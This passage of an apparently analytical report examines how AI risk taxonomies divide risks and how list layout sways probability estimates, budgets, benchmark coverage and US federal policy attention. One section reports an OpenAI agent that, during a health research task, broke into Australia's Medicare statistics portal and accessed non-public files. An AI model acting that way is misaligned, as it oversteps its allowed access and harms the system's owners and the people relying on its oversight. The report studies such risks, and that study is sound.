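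For the other eight models, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different professional backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware model, where the team could compare them, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, so the chain of steps was not the main source of disagreement.

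Dividing an attack into more steps could also make AI look more dangerous in this kind of model, because the researchers mainly want to know how much AI increases the damage. Suppose experts think AI raises the success rate of every step from 80% to 84%. A five-step attack then succeeds 28% more often, and a 14-step attack nearly twice as often. If experts add a few points to each step out of habit, a longer chain will exaggerate the effect of AI while lowering the estimated chance that any single attack succeeds.

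Murray and colleagues deliberately left out many attack routes. They favored attacks that had been common in the past, removed those they considered unrealistic or too similar to others, and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably. Each model follows one path, although a real attacker might have several. The researchers say that entirely new kinds of AI attack would need a different method, and that estimating the total risk from cyberattacks would take many more models. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

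*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the same difficulties. The workshop concluded that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because modelers can cover only some scenarios. Such figures can help compare safeguards but are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough. They may not even be lower bounds, since errors can also push an estimate up. For instance, Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond to attackers who use AI, which could make their estimates too high.

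The experts at the workshop also doubted that finer models are worth their extra complexity when data are scarce. Most current models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links gets harder as models add inputs, because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, while fourteen form 91. Murray and colleagues handle part of this problem by tying their estimates to AI systems' scores on two hacking tests, so that a more capable system can raise the estimates for several steps together.

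Cybersecurity is the easy case because specialists have agreed on a catalogue of attack steps and have records of past attacks. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for loss of control. To model how institutions might gradually come to depend on AI, a researcher would first have to decide what the steps are and in what order, if any, they must happen.

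## What AI risk taxonomies divide finely and what they leave out

A typical list of AI risks covers about a third of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains. Some lists divide catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks quite finely. Lists cover slow dangers that involve many institutions less well, because they put the parts under separate headings and have no entry for the whole danger.

### How much a typical list covers

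Slattery and colleagues recorded which of their subdomains each source framework mentioned. The table compares the results in their 2024 preprint with those in the 2026 version.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Risks collected | about 770 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average share of subdomains covered | 34% | 33% (8 of 24) |
| Largest share covered by one framework | 70% | 83% (20 of 24) |
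| Frameworks that mention AI welfare | 2% | 3% |
| Frameworks that mention multi-agent risks | no such category | 7% |

The average share of subdomains that a framework mentions barely changed, although the database more than doubled in size. The new subdomain lowered the average slightly, because adding a category that few frameworks mention reduces the average even if no framework has become narrower.

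In 2024, the most widely covered domains were AI system safety (mentioned by 76% of the frameworks) and socioeconomic and environmental harm (73%). The least covered were misinformation (44%) and human-computer interaction (41%). Human-computer interaction includes "Loss of human agency", the subdomain closest to a gradual loss of human control. More than half of the frameworks mentioned the subdomain of unfair discrimination, while only 12% mentioned the loss of a shared reality.

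These figures show gaps in coverage but don't measure granularity, because a framework with one sentence about weapons counts the same as one with a whole chapter. Counting the risks collected under each heading would come closer, but a few long lists can dominate the count. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 risks, an average of about 18 each, while the nine added in April 2025 supplied about 600, an average of about 67 each.

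The rules for choosing sources also affect the figures. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they left out documents about a single category of risk. They would therefore have excluded a detailed study of how AI systems might escape human control, however many routes it listed.

Vague dangers were also harder to classify. Slattery and colleagues did not assign 219 of the 1,725 risks to any subdomain, because the descriptions lacked detail or did not fit their definition of risk. The database still contains these risks, but a reader who looks only at the 24 subdomain headings will not see them. When Slattery and colleagues sorted the same 1,725 risks by cause, some descriptions were too broad to use, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to how someone might describe a slow loss of human influence.

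### What the list gained later

When Slattery and colleagues extended the 2022 language-model taxonomy, the risks that most often did not fit it concerned AI system safety, attacks on AI systems, and failures of governance, including competition between developers. Anyone using the 2022 taxonomy as an answer form would have had no obvious place to put misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, covers what can go wrong when AI systems interact, such as collusion or failures that spread from one system to the next. Slattery and colleagues expect such risks to grow as AI systems become more autonomous, yet few of their source frameworks mention them. Some of the others may include such interactions under another risk, as one expert in the Delphi study did.

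The MIT AI Risk Repository added nine frameworks in December 2025, including one on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies and one on AI systems that carry out scientific research. The nine frameworks added about 200 risks but no new subdomain.

This could mean that the list is nearly complete, or that its 24 headings are broad enough to fit almost any risk. "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, could cover both a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian and a laboratory system that mixes the wrong chemicals. The researchers also add only risks from frameworks that others have published, so their list leaves out any danger that no published framework includes.

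Two of the nine frameworks are based on records of real incidents, 499 in one and 135 in the other. Such lists have the advantage of describing events that happened, but for the same reason they will miss any catastrophe that has no smaller precedent.

### How finely the MIT taxonomy divides catastrophe

The MIT taxonomy spreads the routes to catastrophe across several subdomains rather than grouping them in one vague category. At least eight of its 24 subdomains play a part in common accounts of AI catastrophe: weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human agency, power centralization, competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks. Splitting 100 points evenly across all 24 would give these eight a third of the total.

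The AI system safety domain has six subdomains, as many as any other, but three of them are not mainly about catastrophe. One concerns the welfare of AI systems, and two others, robustness and transparency, mostly cover everyday failures.

The remaining subdomains are broad. The misalignment subdomain, for example, covers systems that learned to score well in training without doing what their developers wanted, and systems whose learned goals cause unwanted behavior in new situations. It also covers what such systems might do, including deceiving people, seeking power and copying themselves.

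The definition of "dangerous capabilities" lists eight abilities, from deception and cyberattacks to developing AI. According to the definition, each could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures. Eight abilities and three causes make 24 combinations, so this subdomain could be split into as many entries as the whole taxonomy has.

However, the MIT taxonomy groups many ordinary harms just as coarsely. Its single entry for toxic content covers hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material, profanity, inflammatory political speech and pornography. Because most of its entries are coarse, the taxonomy gives only weak support to the idea that catastrophic risks are divided less finely than other risks.

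### A list of 314 categories

Other taxonomies are far more uneven. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents a taxonomy for testing the safety of AI models, with 314 categories at its most detailed level. The researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They listed every risk mentioned in them and grouped similar risks under broader headings.

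The table compares the result with the MIT taxonomy. The matches are approximate, and each percentage is the number of points an area would get if someone divided 100 points evenly among the lines.

| Area | AIR 2024 categories | Even split | MIT subdomains | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 72 | 23% | 1 | 4% |
| Discrimination | 60 | 19% | 2 | 8% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 18 | 6% | 1 | 4% |
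| Unsafe operation of critical systems | 11 | 4% | 1 | 4% |
| Harm to workers | 4 | 1% | 1 | 4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 0% | 1 | 4% |

Privacy and discrimination have so many lines because the researchers paired each of eight kinds of privacy violation with each of nine types of data, and each of three discriminatory activities with each of 20 personal characteristics. If they had listed each of these items once, the two areas would have 40 lines instead of 132, and their combined share of all lines would fall from 42% to 18%. The researchers concede that companies do not usually try to prevent each of the 72 privacy violations separately, but think the long list can help them consider the problem more carefully.

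The number of categories a taxonomy gives a risk also reflects what governments want to forbid. AIR 2024 has 12 categories for disrupting social order, such as "subverting state power", which come from Chinese rules and the policies of companies that follow them. AIR 2024 describes the enforcement of some of these rules as censorship. It has 11 categories for AI systems that unsafely operate machinery, power grids, nuclear facilities, weapons and other critical systems.

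None of the 314 categories describes an AI system that deceives its developers or resists being switched off. This results from the researchers' choice of sources. Acceptable use policies list what customers may not do with a model, and customers don't ask for a loss of control over AI. The researchers excluded the separate policies under which companies track dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, because they wanted to compare legally binding prohibitions.

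Coverage was uneven even within the chosen sources. The 16 company documents formed 13 sets of policies. More than ten sets referred to each of the three main types of cyberattack, but only six explicitly discussed AI systems that operate unsafely on their own. None covered harm to workers' rights and jobs, although a 2023 White House executive order on AI did.

AIR 2024's detail is useful for its intended purpose, though it was not designed for collecting probability estimates. In tests based on it, the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of harmful requests about automated decisions overall. Within that category, it refused more than 90% of requests about social scoring and insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment. A test that treated automated decisions as a single category would not have shown this difference.

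Detailed categories also help people compare policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists 11 kinds of harassment. Every set of company policies it examined prohibited harassment, but the most thorough covered only six of the 11. The paper therefore argues that many taxonomies with fewer than 50 categories need more depth.

The list would cause problems if someone reused it for another purpose. An organization that reviewed one category a day, for example, would spend 132 days on privacy and discrimination, six on weapons and none on AI systems with goals of their own. The list does divide some catastrophic dangers finely, with separate categories for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It gives more detail to dangers that a user can request and a company can prohibit.

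### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a danger that nobody would ask an AI system to bring about. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who will also be less able to make them do so.

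No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. Each replacement can make sense to the organization that makes it, because competitors who use cheaper and faster AI would otherwise overtake it. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI labor could use that money to lobby for laws that favor AI labor. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe.

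The argument is open to dispute, since people might use capable AI systems to notice the process and stop it, or might keep enough legal power to reverse it. But an expert who takes it seriously will struggle to record that view on the MIT list, because the argument's parts fall under at least eight subdomains.

| Part of the process | Nearest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| AI replaces human workers | inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort |
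| AI shapes what people read, watch and believe | loss of a shared reality; overreliance |
| Governments depend less on their citizens | concentration of power; governance failure |
| People hand over more and more decisions | loss of human agency |
| Whoever refuses falls behind | competitive dynamics |

Suppose an expert thinks gradual disempowerment has a 24% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe, and divides it evenly among these eight lines. Each line gets 3 points, less than the 4.2 it would get from an even split over all 24 lines. The expert's main concern could then look like eight minor ones. Adding up the eight lines later would not recover the 24%, because other experts would have put points on them for different reasons.

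With separate ratings, the same danger could instead count eight times, but still no line would show how likely experts think it is.

Splitting a risk across separate lines of a taxonomy also leaves out the connections between its parts. Someone can expect AI to cause some unemployment, some overreliance and some concentration of power, and consider each manageable. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when each of these problems makes the others harder to correct. If a checklist assigns the problems to separate teams, nobody is responsible for examining how they interact.

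Gradual disempowerment is not inherently harder to name in a taxonomy than other risks, although its boundaries are less clear. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, analyzes six risks: sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, environmental risk, and geopolitical risk. If points were split evenly among the six, the two forms of loss of control would together receive a third.

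### How official lists deal with unlisted risks

Official lists of catastrophic risks are much shorter than the research taxonomies, so how they handle unlisted dangers matters more. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that companies with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

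The Code also requires these companies to search for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This works somewhat like a residual category, except that companies have to investigate it instead of giving it a probability. A company must assess the four named risks in every case, but an unnamed risk only if its own search identifies it.

Gradual disempowerment could fall outside the Code's definition of loss of control, which is people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which every model might remain under someone's control while people in general lose influence. A company would have to identify that as a separate risk to society, and then decide how much its own model contributes to it.

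The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, was published in December 2023 and tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It also committed OpenAI to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked three categories of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed five more for further research, including the ability of models to copy themselves and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI could still add tracked categories, but a tracked risk had to be plausible, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be measurable, meaning that tests of a model's capabilities could indicate how close the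 danger was.

Gradual disempowerment could meet the condition about remedies, since Kulveit and colleagues consider it potentially permanent. The measurability condition is harder to meet. A test can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but no test of a single model can show how far governments have stopped depending on their citizens. The condition has a practical purpose, because a company cannot set a safety threshold for something it cannot measure, but it also favors dangers that engineers can already describe precisely.

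Neither the Code nor the Preparedness Framework calls for an estimate of how much of the total risk lies outside the named categories. Respondents to the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, however, had to give a numerical estimate for "other scenarios".

### One breach under several headings

Categories are harder to apply to real incidents. In September 2026, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the hack happened in June during a health research task.

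At least six of the MIT subdomains have some claim to the incident.

| Subdomain | Reason to include it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent acted against what its designers or users presumably wanted | It may simply have misunderstood the limits of its task |
| Dangerous capabilities | It was able to break into a government system | The subdomain is about mass harm |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | It carried out a cyberattack | The domain is for malicious people, and the task was research |
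| Loss of privacy | It accessed non-public files | Non-public statistics need not contain personal data |
| Lack of robustness | It did not perform its task reliably | It may have been too capable rather than not capable enough |
| Governance failure | OpenAI did not tell the government until September, as Information Age reported | This concerns the response, not the breach |

The "AI system security" subdomain covers attacks on AI systems. Here an AI system was the attacker, so that subdomain doesn't count as a seventh.

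Misalignment is probably the best single choice. Under Slattery and colleagues' rule of one subdomain per risk, the incident would then not appear in the other five. Counting it under all six would make one breach look like six problems. Neither count would be a good measure of danger, because an incident with limited effects would count the same as a disaster.

The breach is also hard to classify in the Causal Taxonomy. An AI system caused it, but whether it was intentional depends on what the agent was trying to do. The breach counts as intentional if breaking in was an expected step toward completing the task, and as unintentional if the agent did not recognize that the files were off limits. Unintentional risks that AI systems cause after deployment make up 14% of the risks in the MIT database, and intentional ones make up 5%. A coder's guess about the agent's aims would therefore decide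 whether the breach looked like a common kind of risk or a rare one.

None of the 314 categories in AIR 2024 fully describes what the agent did either. Several cover the attack itself, such as "network intrusion" and "unauthorized network entry", but a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not detect a breach that began with an ordinary research task. The closest match is the last entry under unsafe autonomous operation, "Other unauthorized actions on behalf of users".

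## Whether finely listed risks receive more attention and money

People dividing a budget tend to give more to an area when the form splits it into more lines, and company managers do something similar. It is much harder to tell whether this tendency has shaped work on AI risk. Counts of test questions and government documents show that some AI risks get far more attention than others, but they do not show that detailed lists are the reason.

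### Money divided among listed groups

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked people to divide hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. When the form listed all five funds separately, people gave the international fund 21% on average. When the form grouped the four local funds under the heading "local", the international fund received 55%. An even split would give it 20% in the first layout and 50% in the second, so the average allocations followed the layout closely.

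In another of their experiments, graduate students advised a university on dividing its financial aid among six income brackets. One form had five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 a year and one for higher incomes, while the other had one bracket up to $75,000 and five above that. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University, then with 98 others who saw both forms side by side and filled in the one that matched the last digit of their student number. The table shows how much aid went to families with incomes of $75,000 or less.

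| | Five brackets up to $75,000 | One bracket up to $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 83% | 17% |
| Fox and colleagues | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Xing and colleagues, one form visible | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| Xing and colleagues, both forms visible | 93.0% | 51.7% |

The Wesleyan participants were dividing $42.6 million, so the choice of form moved about $19 million toward or away from poorer families. Seeing both forms did not measurably reduce the effect. Current aid recipients were as sensitive to the form as everyone else, though they might have been expected to hold firmer views. Fox and colleagues had found weaker effects among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences, so how much knowledge protects against the effect may depend on the task.

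A pull toward an even split cannot fully explain these results. If the pull were equally strong on both forms, λ would have to be 0.68, and people would have to want poorer families to get 119% of the money, which is impossible. People apparently also used the list to decide who counted as poor. Families earning $75,000 to $85,000 received 22.5% when theirs was the second-lowest bracket, while all families above $75,000 together received only 5.3% when they were grouped in the highest bracket. A funder might likewise treat a moderate AI risk as serious on a list of mild risks and as minor on a list that includes biological weapons.

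The effect is less reliable when people pick items for themselves. Fox and colleagues had reported that people choosing candies spread their choices across the bowls. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (2018), Reichelson, Zax and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 participants and found no such effect in adults, even when closely matching the original method.

A foundation that sets a budget for each program therefore faces a choice like the one in the financial-aid experiment, while a foundation that judges proposals one by one may be less influenced by grouping. But grouping can affect single decisions too. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which primary care providers chose aggressive treatments less often when the form grouped those treatments than when it listed each one separately.

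### Budgets with more than one level

Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found a similar tendency in companies' own records. Firms lean toward giving each business unit an equal share of investment, so successful divisions subsidize weak ones. Earlier researchers had attributed this to conflicts of interest between headquarters and the divisions. To rule these out, Bardolet and colleagues asked experienced managers to invest for an imaginary firm, and the managers' allocations still depended on how the firm was split into divisions and subdivisions. An AI company that gives each listed risk its own team may be open to the same bias.

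Fügener, Schiffels and Thonemann (2025), in *Project Portfolio Selection with Strategic Buckets*, studied how people divide a budget first among groups of projects and then among the types of project within each group. A rational participant would have put the whole budget into the type that best matched their appetite for risk. Participants instead leaned toward equal shares at both levels.

Dividing a domain into more subdomains can reduce each one's share of a budget if the budget is split by domain first. An even split over the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains gives each 4.2%. An even split over the seven domains, then evenly within each, gives false information 7.1% and misalignment 2.4%, because the misinformation domain has two subdomains and the AI system safety domain has six.

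Suppose someone then divides misalignment into four lines. On the single-level list, misalignment's total share of the money rises from 4.2% to 14.8%, and every other risk receives less. With two levels, its share rises from 2.4% to 6.3%, and all the extra money comes from other risks in the same domain, such as dangerous capabilities.

Adding a heading may also have changed spending at a large conglomerate that Fügener and colleagues describe. Its local managers had avoided risky projects with high expected returns, but they invested more in them after headquarters asked them to report their budgets for such projects. However, headquarters had also criticized their caution, so they may have been responding to that rather than to the new heading.

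### Weights for goals

Many organizations set priorities by weighting their goals. An agency buying an AI system might give safety, fairness and cost equal weight, then score every product on all three. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

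If the agency split fairness into "equal treatment" and "equal accuracy" and then weighted all four lines equally, fairness's total weight would rise from 33% to 50%. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) puts this effect in the same class as the errors people make with pruned fault trees, and describes both as difficult to correct.

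However, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. The paper's explanation is that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also warn against inferring individual biases from group averages, which tend toward even weights when people disagree. This matters less for the financial-aid experiment, where individual answers typically fell within about 8 or 16 points of the average, depending on the form. A few extreme answers therefore cannot have produced a 45-point gap.

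### What AI benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks for *Bench-2-CoP*. They used a language model to match each question against 22 capabilities and tendencies of AI models from the EU's Code of Practice. The table shows some of the results as average shares over the six benchmarks. The shares overlap because a question can match several categories.

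| What the question tests | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Ability to assist cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 | 0% |
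| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to automate AI research | 0 | 0% |

Less deliberate effort goes into testing for hallucination than these numbers suggest. Nearly 89,000 of the questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional exam questions, where any wrong factual answer counts as a hallucination. Only 738 come from TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit falsehoods. Testing for discrimination is more deliberate, but more than 96% of those questions come from a single bias benchmark, BBQ.

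The zeros reflect which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose, mostly general tests that leading developers report. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also used biosecurity tests from the organization SecureBio, but they did not include these among their six benchmarks.

Tests for the neglected dangers exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four named risks, including loss of control, and described the coverage as still uneven. Because they looked for benchmarks that fit those four risks, their collection can't show how common such tests are. But their public dashboard illustrates how a list can direct attention, since it has a row for each named risk and none for other dangers, such as the concentration of power.

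Prandi and colleagues' figures also allow a rough test of whether finely divided risks get more questions. To compare the Code's four risks, the researchers broke each into the capabilities and tendencies that could lead to it.

| Risk | Components | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 5 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 4 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 0.8% |
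| Loss of control | 7 | 0.4% |

Loss of control has the most components but the fewest questions. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment and only 31 concern the other six components. Most of the misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories.

If finer division attracted tests, we would expect the opposite. But the benchmarks are older than the final Code, so its categories could not have influenced their design. The comparison shows only that the amount of testing can differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the number of categories.

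### What US federal documents mention

Government documents are a better guide to what policymakers pay attention to. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and executive orders. It recorded which of the 24 MIT subdomains each document mentioned, and which of those received "good coverage", meaning that the document clearly described measures against the risk.

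| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
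| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 |

The figure for weapons is uncertain because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions under the weapons and fraud headings. The correct number of mentions for weapons may be 160, the count given for fraud.

Attention does not closely follow expert concern. The experts in the Delphi study gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the third-highest figure, yet only 3% of the documents mention it.

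Adding up the mentions by domain makes it look as though finely divided areas get more attention.

| Domain | Subdomains | Total mentions | Mentions per subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 629 | 105 |
| AI system safety | 6 | 594 | 99 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 516 | 258 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 402 | 134 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 209 | 70 |
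| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 146 | 73 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 132 | 66 |

The two domains with six subdomains each have the highest totals, mainly because a document can count once for every subdomain it mentions. Their averages per subdomain are slightly below the overall average of 110. Someone could cite the total of 629 to argue that Congress cares most about socioeconomic harm, but 518 of those mentions concern competitive dynamics and governance failure.

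Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more coverage when they fit established areas of regulation, as privacy and security do. Coverage tends to be thin where harms are indirect or build up slowly, and where nobody is clearly responsible. Gradual disempowerment fits that description well, but this explanation does not depend on the length of a list.

The counts also leave out most general laws that apply to AI, such as ordinary financial regulation, and they give a minor bill as much weight as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, and the project is still validating its method.

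### Lists that follow attention

Even if finely listed risks do get more attention, the attention may have come first and led to the finer listing. AIR 2024 takes its categories from existing policies, and Slattery and colleagues add only risks from published frameworks. Both methods would make detail correlate with attention even if nobody used the lists to set budgets.

Some harms may also be easy to list and measure. The BBQ benchmark tests for bias related to nine protected characteristics, such as race and gender. Taxonomy writers can use these characteristics as ready-made categories, and benchmark designers can base questions on them. Loss of control has no equally simple starting point for either task. Discrimination could therefore have long lists and many tests without either causing the other.

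Counting by category is also misleading when several risks have one cause. If developers can't tell how an AI system reaches its decisions, they will find it harder to detect misalignment, dangerous capabilities and ordinary errors. A law requiring them to explain their systems could reduce all three, but a coder might record it only under lack of transparency, which 163 of the federal documents mention. The count of 38 documents that mention misalignment may therefore understate how much policy bears on it.

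A single event can also raise several counts at once. The release of a much more capable model could lead to bills on fraud, privacy and weapons in the same month, even if no taxonomy had changed.

Timing could help separate these explanations. The MIT taxonomy gained its category for multi-agent risks after the 2024 version. If the new heading drew attention to these risks, papers and policies on them should have increased faster after it appeared than before, and faster than work on a similarly new risk that got no heading. If the increase began before the heading appeared, the heading probably followed the attention.

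The EU's Code offers a less useful comparison. If companies ran more tests for loss of control after July 2025, that would show that they respond when a code names a risk they must assess. They would respond whether the Code gave loss of control one line or ten. Isolating the effect of granularity would require dividing an existing category without changing anyone's duties.

An experiment would be more convincing. A foundation could give its program officers the same descriptions of AI risks and the same hypothetical $100 million to allocate. Half would see "misuse" as one program, and the other half would see it as four. If the second group gave misuse more money, the extra headings would be the cause, because nothing else would differ between the groups on average. Both groups could then choose among individual proposals, to test whether the effect disappears as it did with candies.

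### Whether one kind of harm crowds out another

Two opposite complaints about AI policy depend on how people divide their attention. One is that present harms, such as biased or false answers, take attention away from possible catastrophes. Prandi and colleagues come close to this view when they say current testing reacts to past failures and is not prepared for future risks. The other is that talk of catastrophe distracts from people AI already harms. O'Donovan and colleagues lean toward this view in their survey of researchers' worries.

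The benchmark figures partly support the first complaint. The tests developers commonly report cover bias and false answers far more than cyberattacks or weapons, and the six benchmarks contain nothing on evading oversight. This imbalance alone doesn't show crowding out, which would mean that more testing of some risks caused less testing of others. BBQ's 58,492 questions would crowd out a test for self-replication only if they used up researchers' time or money, or led people to think existing tests were sufficient.

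The federal documents don't clearly support either complaint. Misalignment, toxic content and environmental harm each appear in 38 of them. Dangerous capabilities appear more often than unfair discrimination, but privacy appears more often than either. Two of the three most-mentioned risks, security and robustness, concern both everyday failures and disasters.

The overall comparison depends on which categories count as catastrophic. The eight MIT subdomains that play a part in common accounts of AI catastrophe average 111 mentions each, and the other 16 average 109, so by this count the two kinds of harm get about equal attention. But many documents about two of the eight, competitive dynamics and governance failure, may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Without those two, the catastrophic group's average drops to 61, which would support the complaint that present harms dominate.

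The depth of coverage partly supports the opposite complaint, that lawmakers neglect present harms. A third of the documents that mention dangerous capabilities describe clear measures against them, compared with 7 of the 36 that mention inequality and worse jobs and 2 of the 38 that mention environmental harm. Yet unfair discrimination and toxic content, which are also present harms, are covered in detail more often than dangerous capabilities are. Lawmakers seem to neglect some present harms and some catastrophic ones, so whether a harm is present or future may not explain how much attention it gets.

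Mentions are also a poor test of crowding out, because a document can add a sentence about weapons without dropping one about discrimination. The average document mentions almost four subdomains. Money and staff time are more limited, so a count of grants by risk would be a better test, provided that it covered several years and recorded amounts as well as shares. If a funder doubled its budget and spent all the new money on catastrophic risks, the share for present harms would halve even though the amount spent on them hadn't changed.

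To show that catastrophic risk crowds out spending on present harms, a study would have to compare funders that started a program on catastrophic risk with similar funders that did not. If the first group then cut its spending on present harms while the second kept its spending steady, that would be good evidence of crowding out. The same comparison, using funders that started programs on bias or misinformation, could support the opposite complaint that present harms crowd out catastrophic risk.

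## Methods for reducing the effect and how well they work

Researchers can try to reduce the effect of how a list is divided by changing the form or by correcting the answers afterward. Both can bring answers from differently divided lists closer together. Showing that the new answers are more accurate is harder, and no correction can add a danger that nobody thought of. So far, researchers have tested these methods on subjects such as hotels and restaurants, basketball and coin tosses.

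### Experience, money and warnings

Recruiting experienced people does not solve the problem. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a 1988 test of hospitality managers by Dubé-Rioux and Russo. When the researchers removed six of the twelve causes listed in one branch of a fault tree, the managers assigned very little of the missing probability to "all other".

Giving people a financial stake doesn't remove the effect either. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a review of the research, describes an experiment by Sonnemann and colleagues in which students traded contracts on sports results. Some could buy one contract covering an NBA team winning 4 to 11 playoff games, while others could buy two, for 4 to 7 games and for 8 to 11. The prices of the two narrower contracts added up to more than the price of the broad one. The gap lasted all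 eight weeks of trading, even though the researchers told each group how the other group's contracts divided the results.

Another easy remedy, naming every possibility on every form so that nobody forgets one, isn't enough to prevent the effect. In a study by Fox and Clemen that the review describes, MBA students estimated the probability that different business schools would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. One form had separate lines for Wharton, four other named schools and "none of the above". The other had one line for Wharton and one for everything else, which named the same four schools. The median estimate for Wharton was 30% on the first form and 60% on the second. An AI survey that puts several dangers on one line can therefore still show the effect, even if it names them all.

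Letting people give a lower and an upper probability, as in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, also left the effect in place.

### Changing the layout

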